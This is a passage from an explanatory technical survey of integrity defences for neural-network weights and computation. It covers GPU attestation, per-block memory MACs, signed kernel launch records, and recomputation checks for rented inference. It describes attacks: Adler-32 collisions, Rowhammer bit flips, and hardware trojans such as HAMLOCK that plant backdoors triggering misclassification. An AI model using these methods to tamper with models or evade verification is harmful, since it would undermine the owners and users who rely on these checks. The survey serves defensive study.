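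All the successful attacks were on weights, and they reduced accuracy to 54% on average. The attacker in these tests avoided the weights that most influenced G. When it could avoid up to 90% of the bits, its success rate rose to about 15%. BitShield's test therefore protects weights less well than a full hash does.

BitShield increased the running time by 2.47% on average. Most of the increases were below 3%, but the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet took 8.22% longer to run, because that dataset has more classes and needs a larger last layer. Computing the checksum repeatedly takes little time partly because these programs are small, with about 43 to 181 kilobytes of code for the full-precision networks.

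Chen and colleagues measured false alarms on two of the networks and found none on ordinary test images at the normal setting. When they gave each network images from datasets it wasn't trained on, BitShield flagged 1.32% of them for ResNet50 and 0.01% for GoogLeNet. These false alarms don't crash the program, since the code's checksum is still correct.

They expect the method to work on any network with computable gradients, but they tested only image classifiers. Yan and colleagues argue that the method is ineffective for quantized models, whose gradients can't be computed. That would exclude many networks on accelerators, but the canaries should still work because they don't use gradients. ObfusBFA, Yan and colleagues' system, inserts random dummy operations to move vulnerable bits away from where the attacker expects them. As with SILK, copies with different arrangements would need separate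 reference digests.

### How an attacker could match Adler-32

BitShield uses Adler-32, a simple checksum, because it is fast. Adler-32 keeps two running totals, A and B. A starts at 1 and increases by the value of each byte. B starts at 0 and increases by the new value of A after each byte. Both wrap around at 65,521, and together they form the checksum. Here it is for four bytes:

| Bytes | A | B | Result |
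|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 3, 4 (approved) | 15 | 40 | the reference |
| 4, 2, 4, 4 | 15 | 38 | detected |
| 6, 0, 4, 4 | 15 | 40 | missed |

B depends on the order of the bytes, so Adler-32 detects the change in the middle row, which the plain sum in the first section missed. But adding 1 to a byte, subtracting 2 from the next and adding 1 to the third leaves both totals the same. An attacker who can write to memory can insert malicious instructions and then adjust a few unused bytes to restore the checksum. The canaries and the unmasking both rely on this checksum, so they would work normally, and only the range of G could reveal the attack.

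This is much harder with Rowhammer. A single flip always changes A, so the attacker needs several flips in suitable places and directions to leave A unchanged. The simulated attackers in BitShield's tests wouldn't have found such a combination, because they built their multi-bit attacks from bits that each went undetected alone.

Replacing Adler-32 with SHA-256 would prevent deliberate collisions but would take longer to compute. An intruder with free write access could still overwrite every copy of c₀ or remove BitShield, so BitShield is better understood as protection against a few bit flips.

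### SAGE: timing the answer from outside

SAGE is designed to defend against an attacker who can rewrite the program. The attacker may control the host's operating system and run malicious code on the GPU. The verifier is a program in an SGX enclave, an area of an Intel processor's memory that the operating system can't read or change. The owner has to trust the enclave and the GPU's hardware and firmware.

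The check works as follows:

1. The verifier copies a checking program to the GPU, in a 512-kilobyte block padded with pseudorandom data.
2. It sends the GPU new random numbers, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
3. Thousands of threads on the GPU compute a checksum of the block, starting from the challenge. The running checksum determines which location each thread reads next.
4. The GPU combines the threads' results and returns the answer.
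5. The verifier calculates the correct answer itself and accepts the GPU's only if it is correct and on time.

The challenge prevents an attacker from preparing the answer in advance. The time limit is meant to catch an attacker who alters the checking program but keeps a clean copy to hash. Redirecting the reads to the clean copy takes extra instructions, so the altered program should be slower.

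This works only if the GPU has no spare capacity to run the extra instructions without taking longer. On NVIDIA's A100, SAGE therefore uses all 108 of the GPU's multiprocessors and all their registers. While some threads wait for memory, others do arithmetic for the checksum. The program also has to be as fast as possible, or an attacker could write a faster version and use the time saved to hide the tampering.

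If the answer passes, the verifier and the GPU establish a secret key, using the checksum as a short-lived secret because nobody else should be able to compute it as quickly. The checking program then hashes the owner's kernel and launches it directly, so an attacker has no opportunity to take over between the check and the launch. The compile-time digest can serve as the reference for this hash. After the kernel finishes, the verifier has to repeat the check before the owner runs another one.

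### What SAGE detected and what it cost

Ivanov and colleagues tested SAGE only on A100s, one in an Intel server and one in an AMD server. They compared four versions of the checking program:

| Version | Instructions | GPU time (seconds) | Share of peak speed | Verifier's calculation, AMD / Intel (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 428 | 0.494 | 99% | 21.6 / 102 |
| Basic, with one instruction added by an attacker | 429 | 0.498 | 98% | 21.6 / 102 |
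| Self-modifying | 8,342 | 0.131 | 75% | 10 / 47 |
| Self-modifying, with an inner loop | 8,342 | 12.4 | 100% | 497 / 2,337 |

SAGE set the time limit for the basic version at 0.4964 seconds, which a GPU running unmodified code would exceed about 0.5% of the time. With one useless instruction added, the minimum time was 0.4966 seconds, so SAGE could detect even this small change, though only narrowly.

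The basic version is still open to an attack in which the GPU runs altered code in one place while hashing the original in another. Self-modifying code is meant to prevent this by repeatedly rewriting one of its own instructions using the current checksum, so that the GPU gets the right answer only if it is running the same code it is hashing.

However, the A100 keeps recent instructions in a cache, so it may still run the old version of an instruction after it has been rewritten. The only way Ivanov and colleagues found to clear the cache was to overflow it with a much longer program. Fetching the extra instructions slowed the GPU to 75% of its peak speed, leaving spare capacity that an attacker could use. Adding an inner loop restored full speed, but the verifier then needed between 8 and 39 minutes to calculate the answer, which they considered impractical. They therefore never showed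 that SAGE could both detect one added instruction and prevent the copying attack while keeping the verifier's calculation time practical.

The random reads can also miss parts of the block. The paper calculates a 0.85% chance that any particular location is never read and calls this negligible, though it is nearly 1 in 100. Repeating the check with a new challenge would reduce the chance to about 0.007%.

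SAGE also slows down the owner's work. It added less than 5% to the running time of kernels that took more than 14.24 milliseconds, which suggests a delay of up to about 0.7 milliseconds per launch. A language model may launch more than a hundred kernels in a few milliseconds, so a delay that long on each one would slow the model far too much. The measurements also don't include the time needed to encrypt data sent to the GPU.

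After the check, SAGE relies on NVIDIA's software to keep other programs out of the memory that holds the owner's code and data. The *GPUBreach* attack broke this kind of separation on the RTX A6000, though the earlier Rowhammer tests found no bit flips on an A100. SAGE also requires the owner's kernels to occupy the whole GPU, so that an attacker can't use the idle parts.

### Why each GPU generation needs new tuning

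The time limit is valid only for the hardware it was measured on. SAGE's verifier needs the exact GPU model, number of cores, memory layout and clock speed. The added instruction slowed the basic version by only about 0.7%, so running the GPU 1% faster than expected would hide the slowdown. A faster GPU elsewhere could also compute the answer in place of the one being checked. To prevent this, the verifier checks the fastest GPU in the machine first and relies on network delay to make answers from other machines late.

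A new generation of GPU can change the instruction format, the number of registers, the cache sizes and how long each instruction takes. Any of these changes could leave part of the GPU's capacity unused when it runs the old checking program. NVIDIA publishes little about its machine code, so Ivanov and colleagues had to work out the A100's instruction format themselves and build a tool to generate the instructions. Their program ran about 230% faster than the same program built with NVIDIA's assembler at its highest optimization setting.

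They expected to need only small changes for Volta and Turing, two earlier generations with similar instructions. For a later design, someone would have to search for the fastest program again and measure a new time limit. NVIDIA could do this more easily than outsiders. It could also add an instruction that clears the instruction cache, which would make the self-modifying version practical without thousands of extra instructions.

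## Hardware checks on every read from memory

Most of the checks described so far run at intervals, so an attacker can alter data after one check and restore it before the next. An accelerator can close this gap for its external memory with a circuit that checks every block of data as it arrives. SILK, the circuit that protects activations and cache data, is one example. Designs of this kind usually attach a MAC to each block:

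MAC(key, address, version, data)

The chip computes a MAC for each block it writes, typically 64 bytes, using a key that never leaves the chip. It stores both the block and the MAC in external memory. When it reads the block back, it computes the MAC again and compares it with the stored one.

### What each part of the MAC prevents

Suppose the toy network's stop weights, 5 and 2, occupy one block and its go weights, 3 and 4, occupy another. The go weights were originally 5 and 4, but the owner has since corrected them. At readings of 3 and 1 the vehicle should stop, by 17 to 13. Here are three ways an attacker who can write to the memory might make it go:

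| Attack | Stop score | Go score | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the stop weights with 1, 2 | 5 | 13 | the data and the key |
| Swap the two blocks, along with their MACs | 13 | 17 | the address |
| Put back the old go weights, 5 and 4, with their old MAC | 17 | 19 | the version |

The first attack requires a new MAC for the altered block. Without the key, the attacker can only guess, and each guess at a 64-bit MAC has a 1 in 2^64 chance of being right. The second attack uses two genuine MACs, but the chip recomputes each one with the address it requested, so neither matches. The third attack, called a replay, uses a MAC that was once correct for the address being read. It fails because the chip now checks for version 2 of the block.

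### Version numbers and hash trees

The chip can detect a replay only if it can reliably determine each block's current version number. If the version numbers are also in external memory, the attacker can restore the old weights, MAC and version number together, and the MAC check will still pass.

Keeping every version number on the chip would prevent this, but there are too many to fit. *SeDA*, a secure accelerator design by Xuan, Wang and colleagues, simulates a chip with 16 gigabytes of protected memory, or about 268 million blocks of 64 bytes. At 56 bits per block, the version numbers would take up 1.9 gigabytes, but the larger of the two simulated chips has 24 megabytes of on-chip memory.

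A hash tree solves the problem by storing only one value on the chip. It is a Merkle tree like Sentry's, but it covers version numbers, and the stored value is its final digest, called the root. To check a version number, the chip fetches the neighbouring values and recomputes the hashes up to the root. An attacker who restores an old version number would also have to change the root on the chip. If each hash covers eight values, a read from the simulated memory could need nine more fetches. The chip can stop early when it reaches a hash it has recently checked and still holds.

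These fetches add a lot of overhead. *Securator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi), which presents another accelerator design, reports that this overhead limited the protected memory in one version of Intel's SGX to between 128 and 256 megabytes. Intel raised the limit to 512 gigabytes in a later version for servers by dropping the hardware checks against altered and replayed data, so that version only encrypts the memory.

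### Predicting the version numbers

Accelerators can often avoid the tree because a neural network uses memory much more predictably than an ordinary program. The chip doesn't write to the weights while it answers requests, so one version number can cover all the weights until the owner updates the model.

Activations change, but usually in an order known in advance. Shrivastava and Sarangi give the example of an image layer with two input channels and three outputs, on a chip that can hold only one output at a time. The chip processes the first channel and writes three partial results, each with version 1. It then reads them back, adds the second channel's contribution and writes them again with version 2. The version numbers are therefore 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, and the sequence repeats for each region of the image.

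They found that the common ways of scheduling a layer all fit one formula:

(1^η, 2^η, …, κ^η)^ρ

Here each version number occurs η times in a row, κ is the highest version, and the whole sequence repeats ρ times. In the example, η is 3, κ is 2 and ρ is the number of regions. The user sends these three numbers for each layer over a secure channel, and a small circuit in Securator generates the version numbers as the chip needs them. Among earlier designs, TNPU kept a table of versions in the host's protected memory, and GuardNN relied on host software to supply them.

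### One MAC for a whole layer

A chip that predicts the versions doesn't need the tree, but it still needs the MACs. An 8-byte MAC for every 64-byte block adds 12.5% to memory traffic. Larger blocks need fewer MACs, but the chip has to fetch a whole block to check it, even when it needs only part of the data.

Securator still computes a MAC for every block, but it doesn't store them individually. It combines them with XOR into a few running totals on the chip. The total W covers everything a layer writes, R covers the partial results the layer reads back, and F covers the finished results when the next layer first reads them. Each version the chip writes should come back once, so at the end

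W = F XOR R.

Suppose version 1 of a block has MAC a and version 2 has MAC b. The layer writes both, so W is a XOR b. It reads back version 1, so R is a, and the next layer reads version 2, so F is b. If an attacker supplies the old data in place of version 2, the chip computes a value other than b and the equation fails.

Data that the chip only reads, such as weights, has a separate total. Reading the same block twice cancels its MAC, so the total should be zero after an even number of reads and equal to one MAC after an odd number. This check seems to miss an attack in which the chip reads a block three times and the attacker supplies the same altered data on the second and third reads, because those two MACs also cancel. The first read is genuine in this attack, so Shrivastava and Sarangi's argument that verifying the first read is enough does not seem to cover it.

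XOR also gives the same result in any order. If each MAC depended only on the data, an attacker could rearrange a layer's blocks without changing the XOR of their MACs. Xuan and colleagues describe this attack, and SeDA prevents it by including each block's address, version, layer and position in its MAC. Securator's MACs already include the version, layer and position, so the attack shouldn't work on them either.

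A more serious difficulty is that consecutive layers may divide the same data differently. The chip works on one tile at a time, a piece of a layer small enough to fit on the chip. Tiles can overlap, and the next layer may use tiles of another size, so the chip may check some blocks repeatedly or compare totals that cover different data. SeDA searches for a block size that suits both layers. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) extends SeDA and calculates the size with a greatest common divisor. If two tiles are 12 and 8 values wide and overlap by 4, the parts outside the overlap are 8 and 4 wide. The greatest common divisor of 8, 4 and 4 is 4, so blocks 4 values wide fit both tiles exactly.

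Combining MACs delays detection. With one MAC per layer, the chip has used all of the layer's data before it finds a mismatch. Both designs by Xuan's group can also use one MAC for all the model's weights, which the chip can finish checking only when the model's answer is complete. The chip therefore has to hold back its output until the check finishes.

To check a combined MAC, the chip must also read everything the MAC covers. This suits the image classifiers in these papers better than a mixture-of-experts language model, which reads only some of a layer's weights for each token. Shrivastava and Sarangi acknowledge that Securator can't handle memory accesses that depend on the data. A mixture-of-experts model would probably need a separate MAC for each sub-network.

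### What the simulations found

These groups got their results from simulations, and none of them manufactured a chip. Shrivastava and Sarangi also built a proof of concept on a reconfigurable chip to see how hard it would be to add Securator to an existing accelerator.

| | Securator | SeDA | 2026 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MAC can cover | a layer | a block, a layer or the model | a block, a tile, a layer or the model |
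| Extra memory traffic, compared with no protection | shown only in a graph | 0.12% (server), 0.03% (edge) | 0.12% (server), 0.03% (edge) |
| Slowdown, compared with no protection | shown only in a graph | under 1% | "negligible" |
| Speed gain over an earlier secure design | 20.56% | about 12% | 12.3% |
| Chip area | 4,210 µm², scaled to 8 nm | graph from a 28 nm model | graph from a 28 nm model |

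The third and fourth rows are easy to confuse. Securator is 20.56% faster than TNPU, but TNPU was 27% slower than an unprotected chip in one of the paper's tests. Securator would therefore still be roughly 5 to 12% slower than an unprotected chip, depending on how the paper calculated these percentages.

For SeDA, Xuan and colleagues simulated a server chip based on Google's first TPU and an edge chip based on a Samsung phone processor. On the server chip with 64-byte blocks, an SGX-style design reduced speed by 22%. MGX, an earlier design that generates version numbers on the chip but still fetches a MAC for each block, reduced it by 11%. With 512-byte blocks, the reductions were 8.5% for the SGX-style design and 4.3% for MGX. SeDA's gain of about 12% is consistent with a comparison against MGX with 64-byte blocks. Against MGX with 512-byte blocks, the gain would be only about 4.5%.

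The 2026 paper repeats SeDA's traffic figures and its timings for the older designs, so it doesn't independently confirm them. It also claims 87.6% better energy efficiency, which appears to describe only the extra energy that protection requires. On the edge chip, MGX with 64-byte blocks used 12.9% more energy for memory access than an unprotected chip, and the new design used less than 1.6% more. Cutting the extra energy from 12.9% to 1.6% is a reduction of 87.6%, but the total energy for memory access falls by only about 10%.

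Securator's area of 4,210 square micrometres includes only one encryption engine, which takes up 3,900, although the design uses four. Counting all four gives about 15,900, which is still under 0.02 square millimetres. SeDA and the 2026 design save area by using one encryption engine where other designs use several, and their graphs compare only the encryption circuits.

The simulated server chip had DDR4 memory with a bandwidth of 20 gigabytes per second. HBM in a data-centre GPU has far higher bandwidth, so the MAC circuits would have to be faster or more numerous to keep up. The results suggest that checking every read needn't add much memory traffic, but they don't establish the overhead on a current GPU running a large language model.

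### Whether NVIDIA's GPUs check their own memory

NVIDIA appears to treat the HBM in its main data-centre GPUs as part of the trusted package. It describes the H100's chip and 80 gigabytes of HBM3 as sharing a single package. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the GPU decrypts incoming data as it moves into "internal protected storage". The security company Edgeless Systems says everything in the H100 runs unencrypted after that, which agrees with what Gu and colleagues found.

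The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has its memory outside the package. In release notes for its confidential-computing software, NVIDIA (2025) says this GPU encrypts its traffic with external memory, but doesn't say the same about Hopper GPUs or the B200. The notes don't mention authenticating the data. As *Tessera* showed, some kinds of encryption let an attacker corrupt weights without being able to read them.

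These documents therefore provide no evidence that NVIDIA's GPUs verify a MAC on each read from their own memory. Leaving HBM unchecked is reasonable if the main threat is somebody tapping a bus. But Rowhammer doesn't need an exposed bus, so the case for leaving HBM unchecked also depends on ECC and on the fact that researchers have tried and so far failed to flip bits in HBM on the GPUs they tested.

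### Malicious data with a valid MAC

A per-block MAC shows that the memory returned what the chip last wrote there, but not whether the chip should have written it. If an intruder's program makes the accelerator write 4, 2, 4 and 4 over the toy weights, the circuit computes a new MAC for them and every later read passes. Per-block MACs covering the page tables could have detected the bit flips that began the *GPUBreach* attack, but the attacker's later writes would have passed the check.

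The same problem arises when the weights are loaded. The owner can't compute these MACs at compile time without the chip's key, so the chip computes them as the weights arrive, whether or not the weights are the approved ones. A load-time check against the compile-time digest therefore has to confirm that they are. After that, MACs can detect changes made directly in external memory, but the chip also has to stop programs from overwriting the weights.

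### Circuits that change the weights after the check

Securator, SeDA and the 2026 design all assume that the accelerator itself has not been tampered with. A hardware trojan in the accelerator can change the block 5, 2, 3, 4 to 4, 2, 4, 4 after it passes its MAC check and before it reaches the multipliers.

*Evil from Within*, by Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, demonstrates a hardware trojan that changes a model's weights inside a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx. Chip designers rarely know which models their chips will run, so the trojan is inactive when the chip leaves the factory and an attacker programs it later. Once the chip is in use, the attacker obtains a copy of the model, works out which few weights to change and loads the new values into the trojan, for instance through a software update or during a car's service. The trojan then replaces those weights as they stream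 into the accelerator.

In the demonstration, the trojan replaced 30 weights (0.069%) in a traffic-sign classifier. The altered network mistook stop signs for right-of-way signs when a trigger pattern covered 6.25% of the image. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and didn't slow it down. Warnecke and colleagues point out that cryptographic checks on the model outside the accelerator can't detect the attack, because that model never changed.

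The attacker needs access to the chip's design or manufacture and, later, to the device in use. Warnecke and colleagues consider this realistic for states and large companies. The classifier was small, with about 43,000 weights, since the 30 replaced weights were 0.069% of the total. The experiment doesn't show how many replacements a large language model would need, or whether a trojan could store them all.

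*HAMLOCK* (2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when a trigger appears. One small circuit detects those values, and another adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen answer. On the malicious chip, the simplest version misclassified every triggered image across four datasets. Without the chip's circuits, the altered model misclassified less than 1% of them, and two backdoor detectors for models did not flag it.

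A hash check is more likely to detect HAMLOCK than the Xilinx trojan, because HAMLOCK changes the stored weights. In both scenarios that Help Net Security describes, the manufacturer makes the changes after receiving the model. An owner who hashed the weights beforehand could detect the changes by reading the weights back from the finished device and comparing hashes. If the manufacturer also quantizes the model, the owner has to independently compute a reference digest for the quantized version.

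The HAMLOCK circuits, synthesised with standard design tools for a 45-nanometre process, added at most about 0.1% to the chip's area. They raised power consumption by up to a few percent on one of the three designs. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author, suggests inspecting finished chips for malicious circuits and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. He expects the method of detecting triggers to work on language models too, but the published tests cover only image classifiers.

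## Verifying which computation actually ran

Even if every read from memory returns the right weights and code, a hostile host can still make a GPU produce a wrong answer by changing which kernels run or what data they read.

### Three approved kernels and a wrong answer

Suppose the toy network runs as three kernels. The Multiply kernel multiplies each weight by its sensor reading, Add sums the products into two scores, and Pick chooses the larger score. For the previous request, the readings were 1 and 3, which gave scores of 11 and 15 and the answer "go". Those scores are still in memory. The readings are now 3 and 1, so the vehicle should stop.

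| What the host does | Scores that Pick reads | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs Multiply, Add, Pick on readings 3 and 1 | 17 and 13 | stop |
| Skips Add | 11 and 15, left over from the previous request | go |
| Runs Multiply, Pick, Add | 11 and 15, left over from the previous request | go |
| Runs all three in order on readings 1 and 3 | 11 and 15, newly computed | go |

The weights and all three kernels match their reference digests in every row. When Pick runs before Add, each kernel still runs exactly once, and the correct scores appear in memory just after the wrong answer is output.

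### A chained record of each launch

A record of every kernel launch can expose all three kinds of tampering. For each launch, the component that keeps the record computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, kernel digest, arguments, input digest).

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The arguments are what the host passes to the kernel, such as memory addresses and array sizes, and the input digest covers the data that the kernel reads. The starting value h₀ can be a nonce from whoever will check the record, so that the host can't present an old one. For the toy network, the three values are:

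- h₁ = H(h₀, digest of Multiply, arguments, digest of the weights and readings)
- h₂ = H(h₁, digest of Add, arguments, digest of 15, 2, 9, 4)
- h₃ = H(h₂, digest of Pick, arguments, digest of 17, 13)

Each value is an input to the next, so h₃ depends on everything before it. If the host skips Add, the chain has two links instead of three. If it runs Pick early, the kernel digests enter in the wrong order. If it supplies the wrong readings, h₁ changes and so does every later value. The recorder only has to sign the last value, and the host can store the list of entries. If the host edits the list afterwards, the edited entries no longer produce the signed value.

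The formula does not cover Pick's output, which is the final answer. It covers Add's output only because Pick reads it, and no kernel reads Pick's output. The record therefore needs one more entry for the answer, or the host could change "stop" to "go" before returning it.

A complete record shows which kernels the chip started, in what order and on what data, but not whether the chip did the arithmetic correctly. If a power glitch makes Add produce 12 instead of 17, the record will correctly list 12 and 13 as the input to Pick, and someone would have to repeat the addition to detect the error.

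Like the measurer in any hash check, the recorder must be outside the host's control. It must sit between the host and the chip's cores, monitor every command and hold a signing key that the host can't use. It must also close the time-of-check gap by ensuring that an input can't change after it is hashed and before the kernel reads it. Graphcore's ITX needs less of this machinery because the binary already includes the order of operations.

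Honest runs should produce the same record, but a GPU's software may place the same array at a different memory address each time, so the recorder should write down which array a kernel used instead of its address. Hashing every input in full would be slow because the recorder would have to reread all the weights for each request.

### GuardNN's signed record

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022) puts the recorder inside the accelerator and avoids most of the repeated hashing. The host still runs the usual machine-learning software and directs the accelerator, but it can use only a few kinds of instruction. None of them makes the chip release the weights, inputs or results unencrypted, so a hostile host can't steal them by combining instructions. It can still order the wrong computation, which the record is meant to reveal.

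A session works as follows:

1. The user checks the accelerator's certificate and agrees on an encryption key with it. The chip clears its old data, keys and hashes.
2. The host passes on the user's encrypted weights and input. The chip decrypts them and hashes each one once.
3. The host sends instructions to run the network's layers. The chip adds each instruction and its arguments to a running hash.
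4. The chip signs the digests of the weights, input, output and instruction sequence with its private key.
5. The user verifies the signature and compares the digests with the expected ones.

Between layers, a MAC on each block of external memory protects the intermediate results, so the chip doesn't need to hash them for the signed digest. The host supplies the version number for reading each result back. A hostile host could supply an old number along with old data, but it has to supply the number through an instruction, so the false number should change the digest.

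The chip will run an altered schedule, as Vaswani and colleagues objected, but a user who knows the correct instruction sequence can detect the change before accepting the answer. Because the untrusted host normally generates that sequence, the user has to compile the network separately on a trusted machine and keep the digest of the resulting instructions as a reference.

Hua and colleagues built only part of this. Their prototype, on a reconfigurable chip from AMD Xilinx, encrypts memory but doesn't check its integrity. It slowed four image classifiers by 0.2 to 3.1%. They also timed the individual instructions for one of the classifiers, VGG:

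| Step | How often | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange keys | once per session | 23.1 ms |
| Import the weights | once per session | 43.3 ms |
| Import an image | every request | 0.1 ms |
| Export the answer | every request | 0.01 ms |
| Sign the record | every request | 4.8 ms |

They call these overheads negligible, which is fair for a large network but not for a small one. The fastest version of the prototype ran AlexNet on about 350 images a second, or one every 2.9 milliseconds, so signing each answer would take longer than computing it. Using one signature for a batch of answers would reduce the signing time per answer. The reconfigurable chip also couldn't attest its own configuration, so a user of the prototype would have no proof that the recorder was genuine.

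The evidence for the version with integrity checks comes from simulations of a chip based on Google's first TPU. The paper reports an average inference slowdown of 1.05%. This is probably a misprint for 1.05 times the unprotected running time, a 5% slowdown, because the paper elsewhere gives VGG's overhead as both "1.05×" and 5%. Conventional memory protection slowed the same simulated chip by 25%.

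### AFTune: hashing intermediate results for a later check

A user who rents GPUs can't add a recorder to them, and the provider may have a reason to cheat, for example by running a cheaper model than the user paid for. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, a system for inference and fine-tuning in which the provider records evidence as the model runs and the user checks some of it afterwards.

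AFTune divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers. The provider saves the activations that pass from one block to the next and sends the client their digests. Like Sentry, AFTune hashes each array in parallel:

1. It lays the array out as one long list and cuts the list into m chunks of a fixed size.
2. Each GPU thread hashes one chunk, giving digests h₀ to hₘ₋₁.
3. The host's processor joins these digests in order and hashes the result: H(h₀ ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ hₘ₋₁).

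The symbol ‖ means "followed by". This is a flatter version of Sentry's Merkle tree, with one round of combining instead of about 20.

When the client asks for a check, the provider loads the chosen block's weights and saved activations into a protected area that uses Intel's SGX or TDX. An attested program there hashes the saved data and compares the digests with those the client received. It then recomputes the block from its input and compares the result with the saved output. The client learns only whether the check passed, so the provider's weights stay secret. Checking one block at a time also lets the work fit in the protected area, which had 16 gigabytes of memory in the tests, too little for a large model.

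The client can rely on digests that the provider computed because each block's output is the next block's input, and the ends of the chain are fixed. The client knows what it asked, and the provider published a digest of the base model's weights beforehand. Suppose the provider wants the toy network to return "go" and treats Multiply, Add and Pick as three blocks. If it saves the true products but false scores of 14 and 16, recomputing Add exposes it. If it saves false products that add up to 14 and 16, recomputing Multiply exposes it. The provider can choose which block to falsify, but it has to falsify one. A client who checks all three blocks will find the false one, and a client who checks one at random has a 1 in 3 chance, as long as the provider commits to the digests before learning which block the client will choose.

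Jin and colleagues measured the overhead on NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Inference took 4 to 14% longer for Llama-3.1-8B and 7 to 15% longer for Qwen3-14B. Larger blocks added less time because they leave fewer activations to hash. For fine-tuning both models, the overhead was 11 to 36% with the simpler of two training methods. Each inference request also required storing 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes of activations, so a service with a million requests a day would store up to 3.8 terabytes daily. A check took 6 to 27 seconds, compared with about a third of a second for the original answer.

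### Why an honest recomputation can give different numbers

AFTune uses digests to confirm that the saved activations haven't changed, but it can't use them to compare the recomputed result with the saved one. Two untampered runs of the same computation often differ in their last digits, so their digests don't match.

The cause is the same order-dependent rounding that lets some backdoors appear during compilation. Language models often use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 256, 1 and 1 in this format gives two answers:

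- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, because 257 rounds back to 256 both times
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

If these were the toy network's stop score, and the go score were 256, the order of addition would determine whether the result was a tie or a clear "stop". GPU kernels usually add in a more precise format, which makes the differences much smaller but doesn't remove them.

On a GPU, many threads each add up part of a long sum, and how they divide it depends on the kernel and on how many requests the GPU is processing together. The same input can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the GPU is busy than when it is quiet. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which the model Qwen-3-235B, given the same input 1,000 times and always choosing its highest-scoring token, produced 80 different outputs. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, so the rest of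 the answer can diverge.

### Making the numbers match exactly

One remedy is to use deterministic kernels, which always add in the same order. A verifier with the same model, software and type of chip can then rerun the request and compare digests. Any difference in the compared data counts as a mismatch.

*LLM-42* (2026) explains that forcing a fixed order of addition on every token slows generation, because it removes much of the parallelism that makes GPUs fast. It proposes generating tokens with ordinary kernels and then having the same model replay them in fixed-size groups, which keeps the order of addition consistent. The server releases tokens to the user only after this replay.

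*MarginGate* (2026) replays even less. A small rounding difference can change the model's choice only when its top two tokens have almost equal scores, so it verifies only those steps. This restored identical output for Llama-3.1-8B after verifying 18.56% of the steps, and for Qwen2.5-14B after verifying 15.05%. The method applies to models that always choose the highest-scoring token, so services that choose tokens partly at random may need different rules.

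Both systems aim for repeatable text, so a verifier could compare digests of the answers. They don't guarantee repeatable activations inside the model, so digests of those could still differ. Both systems also run on the provider's own servers and can't by themselves stop the provider from cheating.

### Accepting small differences

The alternative is to compare the numbers and allow a small error. If y is the saved output of a block and ŷ is the recomputed one, AFTune accepts the block when

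‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ,

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squares and τ is the tolerance. If a cheating provider saves toy scores of 14 and 16 instead of 17 and 13, the error is about 20%, far above any sensible tolerance. But suppose the true scores are 15.10 for stop and 15.00 for go. Saving 15.04 and 15.06 changes the decision with an error of only 0.4%, which a tolerance of 1% would let through.

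Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this in real models. With bfloat16, the smallest changes to the activations that altered a model's answer were often about as large as ordinary rounding errors, so no tolerance could separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and smaller than the changes made in any successful attack. They note that an attacker would struggle to calculate such a change while a user waits for an answer, but they don't treat this as a guarantee and recommend at least 32-bit precision for checking inference. However, they used bfloat16 by default, so their reported inference overheads may not apply to a service that follows this advice.

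Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, uses the provider's answer as the evidence, so the provider doesn't have to save activations. A model normally chooses tokens partly at random, but the provider and verifier can agree on the random seed. The verifier runs the question and answer through a trusted copy of the model to find which token that copy would have chosen at each position. This is faster than generating the answer again because the GPU can process all the positions together. If the provider is honest, more than 98% of the tokens match.

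When the provider's token differs from the verifier's choice, the verifier measures how much lower the provider's token scored. If the toy network's provider claims "go", which the verifier scores at 13, and the verifier's own choice scores 17, the difference is 4. Mismatches from an honest provider come from near-ties, so their differences are close to zero. The verifier averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with the range it measured on trusted machines.

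With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish the approved model from one whose weights the provider had secretly rounded to 4 bits. It was less sensitive when the honest providers used a mixture of A100 and H200 GPUs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the normal differences between these GPUs made a slight change in the randomness setting hard to detect. Token-DiFR is also better at catching a provider that cheats consistently than one that changes a single close decision.

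Karvonen and colleagues also offer a version that compares compressed activations and needs just two tokens to detect the 4-bit weights. Comparing activations can show that the approved model processed a text but not that it generated the text, because a provider can write any text it likes, run the approved model over it and submit the genuine activations that result.

Exact comparison seems best for an owner who controls both the serving machines and the verifying ones, because it detects any change an attacker makes to the data it covers. A customer who uses several providers with different GPUs will probably have to accept results that match within a tolerance.

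### ShadowScope: checking how a kernel behaves

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) monitors side-channel signals instead of recomputing anything. These signals are by-products of a computation, such as its timing or the number of times it reads memory. The software version gets them from the GPU's performance counters.

The owner first runs each kernel under trusted conditions and saves the pattern of its counts as a reference. During normal use, ShadowScope runs a tiny marker kernel before and after each real one. The markers use a rare kind of memory operation, so ShadowScope can easily find them in the counts and compare each kernel with its own reference. It raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row. In one test, the counts for CifarNet, a small image classifier, normally showed eight kernels between the markers. When an attacker skipped the second kernel,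 its segment was missing.

Almusaddar and colleagues tested four attacks on two NVIDIA GPUs:

| Attack | GPU | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a kernel to malicious code | Tesla V100 | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping a neural network's kernels | Tesla V100 | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | GeForce RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing down the memory | GeForce RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |

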